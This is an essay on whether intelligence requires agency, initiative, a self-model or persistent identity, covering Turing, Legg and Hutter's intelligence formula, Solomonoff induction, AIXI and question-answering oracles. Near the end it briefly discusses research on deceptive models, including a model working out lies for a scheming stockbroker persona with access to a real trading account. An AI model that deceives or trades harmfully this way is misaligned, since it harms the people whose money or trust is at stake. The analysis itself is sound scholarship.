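# Whether intelligence requires agency, autonomy, a sense of self or a persistent identity

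## The question and its terms

Intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is the capacity to solve problems, reason and learn. Human adults also have aims, start things without being asked, think of themselves as particular individuals and remain the same person for decades. Philosophers have long asked whether intelligence requires these other properties or only happens to occur alongside them in humans. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make the question practical because they solve problems that many educated people cannot, yet seem to lack most of the other properties.

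Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four UC San Diego researchers whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning, argue that the leading AI models are already generally intelligent. They made the claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, and Johnson explained their reasoning for the university. They take general intelligence to mean breadth, or ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those domains. They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual person has either, or a mind built like a human one. They sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding levels: adequate conversation and basic literacy; olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and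 revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans make. They judge that the leading models have met all but the last.

AI systems are also becoming more autonomous, and the four hold that this adds nothing to their intelligence, though it makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. Others think that a system without goals of its own is not generally intelligent. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner called it plausible that general intelligence needs the ability to form new goals in new situations, which would rule out language models in principle. Still others object that machines lack a self, as the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson did in 1949, when he refused to equate machine with brain until a machine could write a sonnet and know that it had written it.

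### What current systems are

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this to build up an answer. The function's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training and then fixes. A conversation does not change the weights, so nothing of it stays in the model afterwards. A product that seems to remember its user has an added program that saves notes and puts them into the text of the next conversation. An "agent" is the same model run in a loop with tools. The model produces a command, for instance to search the web or run a piece of code, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model produces the next command. The loop ends when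 the model's output marks the task as finished or a limit is reached. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats memory, tools and action as extensions of a language model, and cautions that there is little evidence so far on how they change its cognitive status. Two people who disagree about whether "it" forgets everything may therefore be talking about different things, one about the model alone and the other about the whole product.

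### Turing's list and Lovelace's objection

The complaints about initiative and self are much older than these systems. Alan Turing, the English mathematician who helped to found computer science, discussed them in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. (Another group at UC San Diego ran such a test and reported in March 2025, according to Johnson, that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.) Turing then went through the objections he expected. One kind grants that machines can do a great deal but holds that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include "have initiative" and "be the subject of its own thought", along with falling in love and enjoying strawberries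 and cream.

Turing thought that people usually based such statements only on the machines they had met. Those machines were ugly and each served one narrow purpose, so people concluded that all machines had to be like that, much as an English child might conclude that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. This is a good reply to "no machine ever will", but it doesn't settle the dispute between Conner and the San Diego four over whether a machine that never acquired initiative could still be intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* comes closer to that dispute by asking whether intelligent creatures from elsewhere in the universe would have to be able to do everything on the list. Obviously they would not have to enjoy strawberries. It is less obvious that they could lack initiative and self-reflection, and anyone who wants to remove those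 from the list has to argue that they too are human peculiarities.

Turing replied directly to the objection that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. When a machine is solving x² − 40x − 11 = 0, that equation is, in a plain enough sense, its subject matter. A machine can be its own subject matter in the same sense: it can help to write its own programs, predict the effect of a change in its own structure, and modify its programs in the light of its past behaviour. This argument establishes that a machine can use information about itself. Jefferson wanted more, a machine that felt pleasure at its successes and knew that it had written its sonnet. Turing's response was to propose questioning the machine. If it could defend its choice of words line by line, explaining that "a spring day" would not scan where the sonnet has "a summer's day", he doubted that Jefferson would still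 call it an easy contrivance.

Turing's 1950 paper gives no separate reply on initiative. He put page references beside the items he took up individually, and "have initiative" has none. He had said more about it in a 1948 report that stayed unpublished until 1968. Numerico, in *The New Machine*, reads that report as centring on a choice between a machine of perfect discipline and a machine with some initiative, which will therefore make mistakes. Turing described "unorganised machines", networks of similar units connected more or less at random, with incomplete instructions. Where the instructions ran out, the machine made a random choice; a "pleasure" signal from a trainer made the choice permanent and a "pain" signal cancelled it. Initiative of this kind means trying a step that no instruction fixes, which a machine could do often without ever starting anything unasked.

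The most famous objection on Turing's list has the same ambiguity. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing answered that she was describing the evidence of her own day. The Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any other digital machine, including one that did originate things, if such a machine is possible. He also addressed the complaint that a machine never does anything really new, replying that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow from what he was taught. He disputed the claim that machines never surprise us, since they often surprised him, usually because he had done his sums in a hurry. He added that people wrongly assume that anyone who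 knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues found Turing's point about surprise feeble, because a program can surprise us when we are careless or not clever enough to foresee what it will do, without having originated anything. The encyclopedia's answer is that people originate something nearly every time they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. By that standard, current language models originate text constantly. But "originate" can also mean "begin", and a model that writes a sonnet on request has not begun anything in that sense, even though the sonnet is new. Turing compared a machine that responds to an idea and then falls quiet to a piano string struck by a hammer. He thought most human minds were not so different, since they produce, on average, less than one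 idea in reply to each idea presented to them.

### The terms

Ordinary speech uses most of the words in this dispute loosely. With fixed meanings they come apart.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The capacity to solve problems, reason and learn; which further abilities belong to it is part of the dispute | A child works out how to win an unfamiliar board game |
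| General intelligence | Intelligence that covers many different kinds of problem, as a human adult's does | The same woman does her taxes, settles a quarrel and picks up some Spanish |
| Agency | Selecting actions because of their expected results, in pursuit of a goal, whoever set the goal | A taxi driver takes the back streets to get a passenger to the station on time |
| Initiation | Starting an activity without a prompt, instruction or schedule | A man with a free Saturday begins to repaint the fence |
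| Oracle | A system that answers questions and pursues no goals beyond answering | A directory-enquiries line: the caller gives a name and gets a number |
| Self-model | Information a system holds and uses about its own state, abilities or place in the world | A phone dims its screen when its battery runs low |
| Sense of self | Experiencing or conceiving of oneself as a particular someone, which is more than having a self-model | A woman finds an old class photograph and thinks "that was me" |
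| Memory continuity | Keeping what one learns or experiences from one episode to the next | A barista remembers a regular's order |
| Persistent identity | Being one and the same individual over time | A man still owes the loan he signed for twenty years ago, though he has forgotten the signing |
| Moral responsibility | Being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one has done | Neighbours blame the driver who hit the wall, and not the car |

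General intelligence is not quite the same as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a label that people apply to several different thresholds. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the San Diego four, criticizes them for slipping from one term to the other.

The words "whoever set the goal" matter because somebody who says that a machine has no goals of its own may mean that it pursues none, or that it pursues goals other people gave it, as the taxi driver does. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) treats motivation, which takes knowledge of a present state and a desired future one, as a condition of intelligence, but treats creating new goals as a human property that an intelligent system can lack. Conner's proposal would make forming goals a condition as well. By contrast, the journalist Benj Edwards, quoted by Willison (2025), called language models "intelligence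 without agency". Pinker, a psychologist, rules out that combination by defining intelligence as using information to attain a goal.

Philosophers often use a stricter definition of an agent than the one in the table. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes an intentional agent as one that acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Whether a language model, which may give inconsistent answers to different users, has any such states is debated. Agency in the table's less demanding sense does not require them.

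"Autonomy" needs the most care, because engineers, philosophers and biologists use it for different things. Engineers mean operational autonomy, which is how much a system does without human intervention once it has a task. Philosophers mean self-government, which is acting on goals and principles that one can examine, endorse and revise, for example by giving up meat after thinking it over. Biologists mean self-maintenance, which is keeping oneself in existence by one's own activity, as a dandelion does when it regrows a leaf. A dishwasher has a fair amount of operational autonomy but doesn't govern or maintain itself. A hospital patient who depends on nurses and machines for every bodily function can still weigh up a treatment and refuse it, so the patient has self-government with hardly any of the other two.

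Several apparent disagreements disappear once the different senses of autonomy are separated. Danks means operational autonomy when he describes AI systems that affect the world without a human in between. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, likewise rate a system's autonomy separately from its performance and generality. Jaeger, in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), is concerned with self-maintenance. He argues that every organism manufactures itself and has continuing to do so as its first goal, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from outside. He grants that machines can select among tasks without direct human intervention. A reader could therefore accept both Jaeger's account of organisms and what the four San Diego researchers say about increasingly autonomous machines, and still have no view on whether any machine governs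 itself.

### What "required" can mean

The claim that intelligence requires some property X also has three readings. X may be a constitutive requirement, meaning that having X is part of being intelligent, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. It may be a developmental requirement, which a creature needs to become intelligent but perhaps not to remain so. Or it may be an instrumental requirement, which a system needs to do certain tasks well. A person who remembered nothing from previous days would be a poor project manager, but this alone would not show that she was unintelligent.

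A dissociation, a case in which one capacity is present and another is absent, tests the constitutive reading directly. If X is part of intelligence, then every intelligent thing has X, so a single intelligent thing without X refutes the claim. People who have both don't establish it, however many there are, because evolution could have bundled two separable capacities together. A case of X without intelligence doesn't test the claim either. The phone in the table has a self-model and no intelligence, which shows that a self-model is not enough for intelligence, but not whether intelligence needs one. Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, distinguishes a necessary condition of general intelligence from a constituent of it, and takes critics to be asserting only the former. The test works for both, since every intelligent thing would also have to have a constituent of intelligence.

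The San Diego four use a dissociation to answer the objection that language models have no body. According to Johnson, they say that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that his intelligence did not suffer. Conner objects that Hawking was still an embodied human being, and an autonomous agent too. Conner's objection is sound, and it shows that one has to name the missing property exactly. Hawking's case shows that intelligence does not require the ability to move and speak unaided, but it does not show that intelligence can exist without a body, still less without agency.

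Hawking's case is also not evidence about development, because he moved and spoke normally as a child and fell ill as a young man. The same is true of anyone who loses a capacity as an adult. Testing whether intelligence needs a capacity in order to develop requires someone who never had it or lost it very early. Turing mentioned such a person in his 1950 paper, Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two. He thought her example showed that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

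Language models solve hard problems but lack initiative and lasting memory, so they look like examples of intelligence without either. Critics, however, dispute whether the models are intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on the Daily Nous post, argued that a large enough look-up table could return all the right answers with no intelligence, so good output does not settle the matter. Anyone who offers a language model as proof that intelligence does not require initiative or lasting memory must first answer that argument. Another commenter, David Duffy, compared a model's failure to recall earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and added that such deficits do not rule out general intelligence. A patient whose reasoning tests as normal is better evidence for that than any model, because nobody doubted her intelligence to begin with.

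## What definitions of intelligence already include

Some definitions of intelligence include one or more of the disputed properties. If intelligence is defined as pursuing one's own goals, for example, then a machine without its own goals is not intelligent, and no evidence from patients or experiments could show otherwise. It therefore matters which of these properties a definition includes and why.

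*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects about thirty definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists. Seven of them show how much the definitions vary in what they require.

| What it builds in | Definition of intelligence | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The ability to carry on abstract thinking | Lewis Terman |
| Learning | The capacity to learn or to profit by experience | W. F. Dearborn |
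| Purpose, whoever supplies it | The ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment | David Wechsler |
| Goals of one's own | Skill in achieving whatever one wants to attain in life | Robert Sternberg |
| Awareness of what one is doing | Being aware, however dimly, that one's behaviour bears on an objective | J. Drever |
| Initiative | Judgement, also known as good sense, practical sense, initiative and adapting to circumstances | Alfred Binet |
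| Staying alive | The mental ability to sustain successful life | K. Warwick |

None of the seven definitions mentions remaining the same individual or deserving blame. Only Binet's mentions initiative, which he gave as another name for good judgement, so he may have meant resourcefulness more than starting things unasked. His 1905 intelligence test fits that reading, because a child could do well on all thirty of its short tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, without starting anything unasked.

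Two collective statements on intelligence carry more authority than any one psychologist's definition. Linda Gottfredson wrote the first in 1994, and 52 experts signed it. Ulric Neisser and colleagues wrote the second for the American Psychological Association in 1996. Gottfredson's definition includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Neisser's lists mostly the same abilities and adds adapting to the environment. Planning requires a goal and learning from experience requires some memory, but neither definition includes choosing one's own goals, initiating action or having a sense of self.

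These lists omit aims and a self, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence doesn't need them. Psychologists drew up the lists to describe how people differ, and everyone they test has aims and a self. Properties that everyone shares cannot explain why one person scores higher than another, so the lists would leave them out whether or not intelligence needs them.

### A formula for intelligence

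Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit humans, dogs, flies and chatbots. They drew on what ten of the psychologists' definitions had in common to write their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had chosen those ten definitions because they took a similar view, so the agreement among them is a little less significant than it seems. Legg and Hutter then expressed their definition mathematically.

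In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. The reward is there because a tester cannot tell every agent in words what it should achieve. Nobody can explain a trick to a dog either, but a trainer can hand out treats. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

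The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
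- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A long irregular string has high complexity, because no short program produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
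- Υ, the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to the razor. Legg and Hutter concede that nobody can compute K exactly, and that measuring program length on a different machine may reverse the ranking of two agents. These problems are serious for ranking agents but matter less here, since any other set of weights would still leave an agent and a reward in the formula.

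The definition requires very little of an agent, however. A program that prints the digits of a number counts as one, and so does a person pushing buttons. Although the verbal definition mentions achieving goals, the formula only adds up the reward the agent receives, regardless of how it chose its actions. A rule that happens to collect as much reward as a system that selects each action for its expected result therefore gets the same score, though only the system has agency in the sense used here.

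In Legg and Hutter's measure, the environment determines what earns a reward, so the goal comes from outside the agent. They considered building a goal into each agent but decided against it, because the agent would then have only that goal. They also considered letting the agent control its own reward, which would be closer to a self-chosen goal. They saw that the measure would then fail, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward for ever. The formula therefore could not work if agents were free to decide what counted as success.

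They also concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, a concession that people who cite the definition tend to omit. They set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. That is a reason to include goals in a measure of intelligence, but not a reason to think that intelligence without goals is impossible.

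### Two levers

A small case shows which properties earn points. Take two environments of ten rounds each, with equal weight. Both have a lever A and a lever B. In one environment A pays 1 every round and B pays nothing, and in the other B pays and A doesn't. The agent has no way of telling in advance which environment it is in. (Dividing every payment by ten would respect the limit on total reward and leave the comparison as it is.)

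A policy without memory treats every round as the first. If it always pulls A, it scores 10 in one environment and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5 per round. Choosing A with any other fixed probability, such as by tossing a coin, also averages 0.5, because whatever the policy gains in one environment it loses in the other. A policy that remembers its first pull and the result can start with A, stay with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switch to B for good. It scores 10 in one environment and 9 in the other, an average of 0.95 per round. A slower learner that needed five unrewarded pulls before switching would average 0.75.

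Memory and fast learning therefore raise the score, but the memory has to last only as long as the game. A language model that played all ten rounds in one conversation could reach 0.95, because the earlier rounds would be in its text. If each round came in a new conversation with no saved notes, the same model with the same weights could do no better than 0.5. How much a model appears to forget therefore depends partly on where somebody chose to end the episode.

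In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter and Legg, still use the measure as informal grounding for what they mean by human-level and superhuman AI. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is a learning algorithm. Genewein and colleagues argue that it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method together, judged over a whole lifetime of learning, and not with a finished model, whose weights no longer change. The finished model is then one stage in the lifetime of the learning system that has the score.

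The lever game doesn't test whether an agent can act without being prompted. The environment moves first and the two sides then take turns, which Legg and Hutter do not regard as a serious restriction. Because another observation always comes, an agent that would sit idle for ever without one loses nothing.

An agent does lose points for being passive once its turn has come. Another of their environments is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or it can climb for no reward and then slide down in the next round for sixteen times what resting would have earned in that round. An agent that considers only the next reward prefers to stay at the bottom, while one that estimates the next two rewards has a reason to climb. Looking ahead therefore raises the score, which makes it an instrumental requirement for this task. Finding the slide also takes initiative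 of the kind Turing described in 1948, because no instruction mentions climbing. The formula rewards that initiative too, but it never rewards acting out of turn.

### Having goals and being able to achieve them

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used this definition to criticize language models in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a system must have goals to be intelligent, and that predicting the next piece of text is not a real goal because it changes nothing in the world.

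McCarthy defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which doesn't require having goals. A locksmith can open thousands of safes that she has no wish to open. The definition also covers only the computational part of an ability. In driving to Leeds, that part is finding the route, which a navigation program does without wanting to go there.

Sutton needs a further premise, presumably that an ability requires a standard of success. That is plausible, and it is roughly why the formula includes a reward. But the person asking the question can supply that standard. Developers also now train language models on mathematics and code by rewarding correct answers, so a standard of success has already shaped what these models do, whether or not we call it their goal.

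François Chollet, another AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) summarizes his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill on novel tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue had plenty of skill but hardly any capacity to gain more. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

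Chollet's definition makes learning part of what intelligence is. A system that had mastered every known task and could learn nothing further would be skilled but not intelligent. The definition does not require a system to choose its own goals, since a tester can set the tasks, although ARC-AGI-3, the newest of his tests, leaves the player to work out the goal. Legg and Hutter use a narrower sense of efficiency. They count how fast an agent learns from experience but ignore how much computing it uses. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

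### Ladders and lists

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the upper levels of Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* scale. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is a Virtuoso in one narrow field. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of how people deploy a system, so a system could reach the highest level and still act only when asked.

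The company's later list comes closer to the disputed properties. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, it proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

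Metacognition includes knowing one's own abilities, limits and habits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing errors. These all require information about oneself, so the list implicitly includes a self-model. Executive functions include setting goals and keeping to them. This could mean having goals of one's own, but it could also mean setting sub-goals for an assigned task, since solving a problem on this account already involves breaking it into sub-goals. Memory includes remembering to carry out a plan at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. This is close to initiating an action, although an earlier plan and a cue trigger it. The list does not include a sense of self or a persistent identity.

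Burnell and colleagues offer the ten faculties as a hypothesis. They expect a system with a marked weakness in any of them to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, though they allow that parts of human cognition may turn out not to matter in machines. On this hypothesis, a system needs a self-model to match the range of human performance, but this doesn't imply that a system without one has no intelligence at all.

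The ten-faculty framework also separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, and it leaves out tendencies such as willingness to take risks. Starting things unasked seems to be at least partly a tendency. For example, a mathematician who works only when his students bring him problems may be as good at mathematics as colleagues who find their own.

An earlier definition of AGI was more demanding. Burnell and colleagues recall that Legg suggested the term as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, which defined AGI partly by "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Legg then co-wrote the formula, which requires neither. He later co-wrote the ladder and the list of ten, and the list includes a milder form of self-understanding. A few people who knew one another thus introduced the requirement, dropped it and partly restored it, and no experiment on whether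 intelligence needs a self explains these changes.

Some researchers measure agency separately from intelligence. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) use five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy (operating without outside guidance), goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency across memory, context and intent). The separation is useful but incomplete, because most definitions of intelligence also include learning. If systems that score high on agency also score high on intelligence, this overlap will explain part of the correlation.

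### Whether the dispute is only about words

Whether a machine counts as intelligent depends on which of these definitions is used. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under performance-based definitions. It failed under definitions that rank systems by level of capability, definitions based on skill acquisition, and an approach based on human ability testing. The result under economic definitions was undecided because there was too little evidence about how much labour the systems replace. One person did all the scoring and the systems have since improved, so particular results may have changed. More data would not remove the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things. Aguilera Briones notes that when researchers reported "sparks"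 of general intelligence in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed on what the model did but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides try to state their disagreement without using that word. If they cannot find anything left to disagree about, the dispute was only about the word.

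Suppose Sutton and the four San Diego researchers had to stop using the word "intelligent". They could still agree that a language model solves olympiad problems, that its weights stay fixed while people use it, and that much of its training consisted of predicting text. If they agreed about everything else too, Sutton's complaint would only be about vocabulary. But he also expects systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions to overtake systems that learn mainly from human writing, and he can make that forecast without the word "intelligent".

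Conner's proposal about the ability to form new goals can be read in the same two ways. The first reading is a testable prediction that a system without this ability will fail in circumstances an ordinary adult can handle. The second is that such a system would not be generally intelligent even if it never failed at anything. If we avoid the word "intelligent", it is hard to say what the second reading adds to the agreed fact that the system does not form new goals.

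Like Conner's second version, claims that a property is part of what intelligence is tend to fail once the word "intelligence" is banned. Claims that a property helps a system perform, or that nothing becomes capable without it, can still be made. This is a good reason to spend more effort on the second kind of claim, and it suggests that some critics of AI would do better to drop the word. "It has no goals, so it will come to a halt when its instructions run out" is a more interesting and much riskier objection than "it has no goals, so it isn't really intelligent".

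A practical dispute over the definition of AGI also remains, because whoever sets the definition determines when someone can announce that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones points out that the timing can change company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. The parties could debate those consequences directly, by asking what a particular system must be able to do before a particular rule applies to it, without first settling what intelligence is.

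### The objection to judging by performance

A critic may reply that the ban on the word hides the real disagreement, which is about what goes on inside the machine. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes this case against the San Diego four. He attributes to them functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. (Philosophers usually mean something more specific by the word, a view about the roles that internal states play, and a functionalist of that sort can care a great deal about what happens inside.)

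His main charge is that the reasoning is circular. Engineers build language models to produce text that reads like the work of a thinking person, and then people take the text as evidence of thought. He argues that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that saying it does know the law is a further claim. He thinks the word "intelligent" encourages people to imagine a humanlike process behind results produced in another way, though he does not think the models are useless.

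The charge is strong against tests of imitation, where the only standard is sounding human. It is much weaker where answers are judged on something other than how they sound, such as whether a proof has a gap or a program runs. Salvaggio accepts this for code, granting that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. Even then, the model's training data may include the answers. Good test design can deal with that kind of circularity, and Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for private test questions and for an independent party to check the results.

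Legg and Hutter bluntly give the functionalist reply to the distinction between "as if" understanding and real understanding. If understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, their measure already captures it, since it covers all such situations. If understanding makes no difference anywhere, they do not see how one would define it. They say the same about consciousness. They also accept that an enormous look-up table would get a high score if it succeeded across a wide range of environments, and they do not care how it works inside. Maudlin raised the look-up table against the San Diego four, and the philosopher Ned Block had raised it decades before.

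Many people will find this hard to accept, and the lever game suggests why. A table with an entry for every possible history of pulls and payments over ten rounds needs 349,525 rows. The rule "stay if it paid, switch if it didn't" takes one line and would still work in the eleventh round, for which the table has no entry. The formula gives both the same score over ten rounds. Chollet's definition might distinguish them, since it considers how the skill came about, and so might a functionalist who looked at internal processes. One can therefore reject scoring by output alone without adding initiative, a self or an inner life to the definition of intelligence.

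Salvaggio has a better point about tasks with no clear standard of success, such as consoling a lonely person or writing about police brutality. The formula adds up rewards, so it does not help where people cannot agree on what should earn one. But such cases limit what anyone can measure in humans as much as in machines, and they do not show that intelligence also requires a self or a will.

Salvaggio describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, "an impulse to produce and resolve doubt" that one needs in order to weigh evidence. Much of this can be tested. Researchers can study a system's metacognition by checking whether its confidence matches its accuracy, whether it notices its mistakes and whether it changes its answer when the evidence changes. These tests do not cover the impulse itself, which would add something like initiative to the definition. Salvaggio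 acknowledges that others may describe intelligence differently, and he does not argue separately that a system without the impulse must weigh evidence badly.

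## Predicting and answering without pursuing a goal

A system could weigh evidence and report how likely something is without having a goal that the answer serves. An ideal case is the easiest way to discuss whether such a system could be fully intelligent. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, described an ideal method for predicting the next item in any sequence that a computer could have produced.

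Solomonoff's method treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. Suppose the data so far are a string of bits, x. The method discards every program whose output does not begin with x and gives each survivor a weight of 2^(−length), much as Legg and Hutter weight environments. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then

P(1 | x) = W(x1) / (W(x0) + W(x1)),

where W(x1) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x followed by 1, and W(x0) is the total for x followed by 0. If only two programs survived, a 10-bit one that continues with 0 and a 13-bit one that continues with 1, the weights would stand at 8 to 1 and the predictor would give 0 a probability of 8/9. If a 1 then arrived, the shorter program would drop out and the longer one would make all later predictions.

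Genewein and colleagues note that no method accumulates less prediction error than Solomonoff induction, on average over all computable environments. No real computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce another bit. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large model to predict internet text roughly approximates it, and that the approximation improves with scale.

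The ideal predictor learns from everything it sees and finds hidden patterns as fast as the data allow. But nothing in its formula depends on whether a 0 or a 1 would be better for anybody. If such a predictor counts as intelligent, intelligence does not require a goal.

### One line from predictor to agent

AIXI, the top scorer on Legg and Hutter's measure, keeps Solomonoff's predictor and adds actions, rewards and a time horizon. The candidate programs now take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards. For each action open to it, AIXI computes the total reward it can expect up to the horizon, assuming that it also picks the best action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest total. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because trying an unfamiliar lever raises the expected total whenever the information is likely to pay off later. (AIXI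 has no way to represent itself as part of the world it predicts.)

The two designs differ very little. Suppose a predictor gives action 1 a 0.6 probability of success and action 2 a probability of 0.3. Adding a one-line rule, "take the action with the larger number", turns the predictor into an agent. The rule contains no knowledge of levers, patients or markets, and deleting it leaves the system's knowledge intact. It is hard to see how adding it could make an unintelligent system intelligent.

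The example is a little too easy because it compares only two actions. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 plans, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Finding a good plan quickly therefore takes an ability that Solomonoff's formula does not include. But a system can have this ability without acting on the plans it finds. For example, a chess program can search millions of positions to analyse a famous game for a magazine without playing a move against anyone.

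For the example to work, somebody must also have decided what counts as success, and 0.6 must be the probability of success if the system takes the action. That probability cannot always be estimated from past records because, for example, patients who took a drug may have been sicker to begin with than those who did not.

### Systems that only answer

Genewein and colleagues ask whether AGI has to be "agentic" and conclude that high-level cognitive ability can in theory be separated from agency. Their main example is an oracle that answers questions at a superhuman level. They still expect the most consequential systems to be autonomous agents, because human supervision is slow and expensive. That forecast is about what people will build, so it doesn't contradict their theoretical conclusion.

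An oracle needs more than good prediction of text. A perfect predictor of exam scripts would reproduce the mistakes students usually make. If its prompt were an unproved conjecture followed by the word "Proof", the most likely continuation might be a failed attempt, even if the system knew enough to write a correct proof. Good answers require a model of what is true, and a way of asking that draws on that model instead of on what people tend to write.

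The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system of this kind, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a sentence in its data as something somebody wrote, which may or may not be true. Bengio and colleagues want it to help with research and to check other systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to do harm. Their motive is safety, but the design is also relevant to intelligence, because forming theories, drawing consequences from them and revising them when the evidence changes is a large part of what we admire in scientists.

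A human scientist also picks the problem and decides which experiment to run. Scientist AI could rank experiments by how informative each would be, and a person could run the best one. The person would then supply the agency in the combined system.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, an independent researcher's preprint, argues that a model does not have an objective merely because a character in its prompt does. This addresses the objection, sometimes raised, that language models already show goals of their own because they can convincingly play a scheming stockbroker or a jealous lover. He describes a guessing game in which a user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the software always selects the most likely next fragment of text up to that point, the model is in exactly the same state in every run. If the software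 selects fragments at random when the user later asks for the number, different runs can give different numbers. The model therefore had no particular number before the question, although it had played the part of someone who did.

Shkolnikov's argument works well against inferring a private aim from a convincing performance. It is weaker against agency as defined here, since the goal may be somebody else's. A model that works out which lie would best serve the fictional stockbroker is at least partly choosing its words for their results, on the stockbroker's behalf. If the model has access to a real trading account, its trades move real money whether the goal is its own or the stockbroker's.

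### Choosing what to compute

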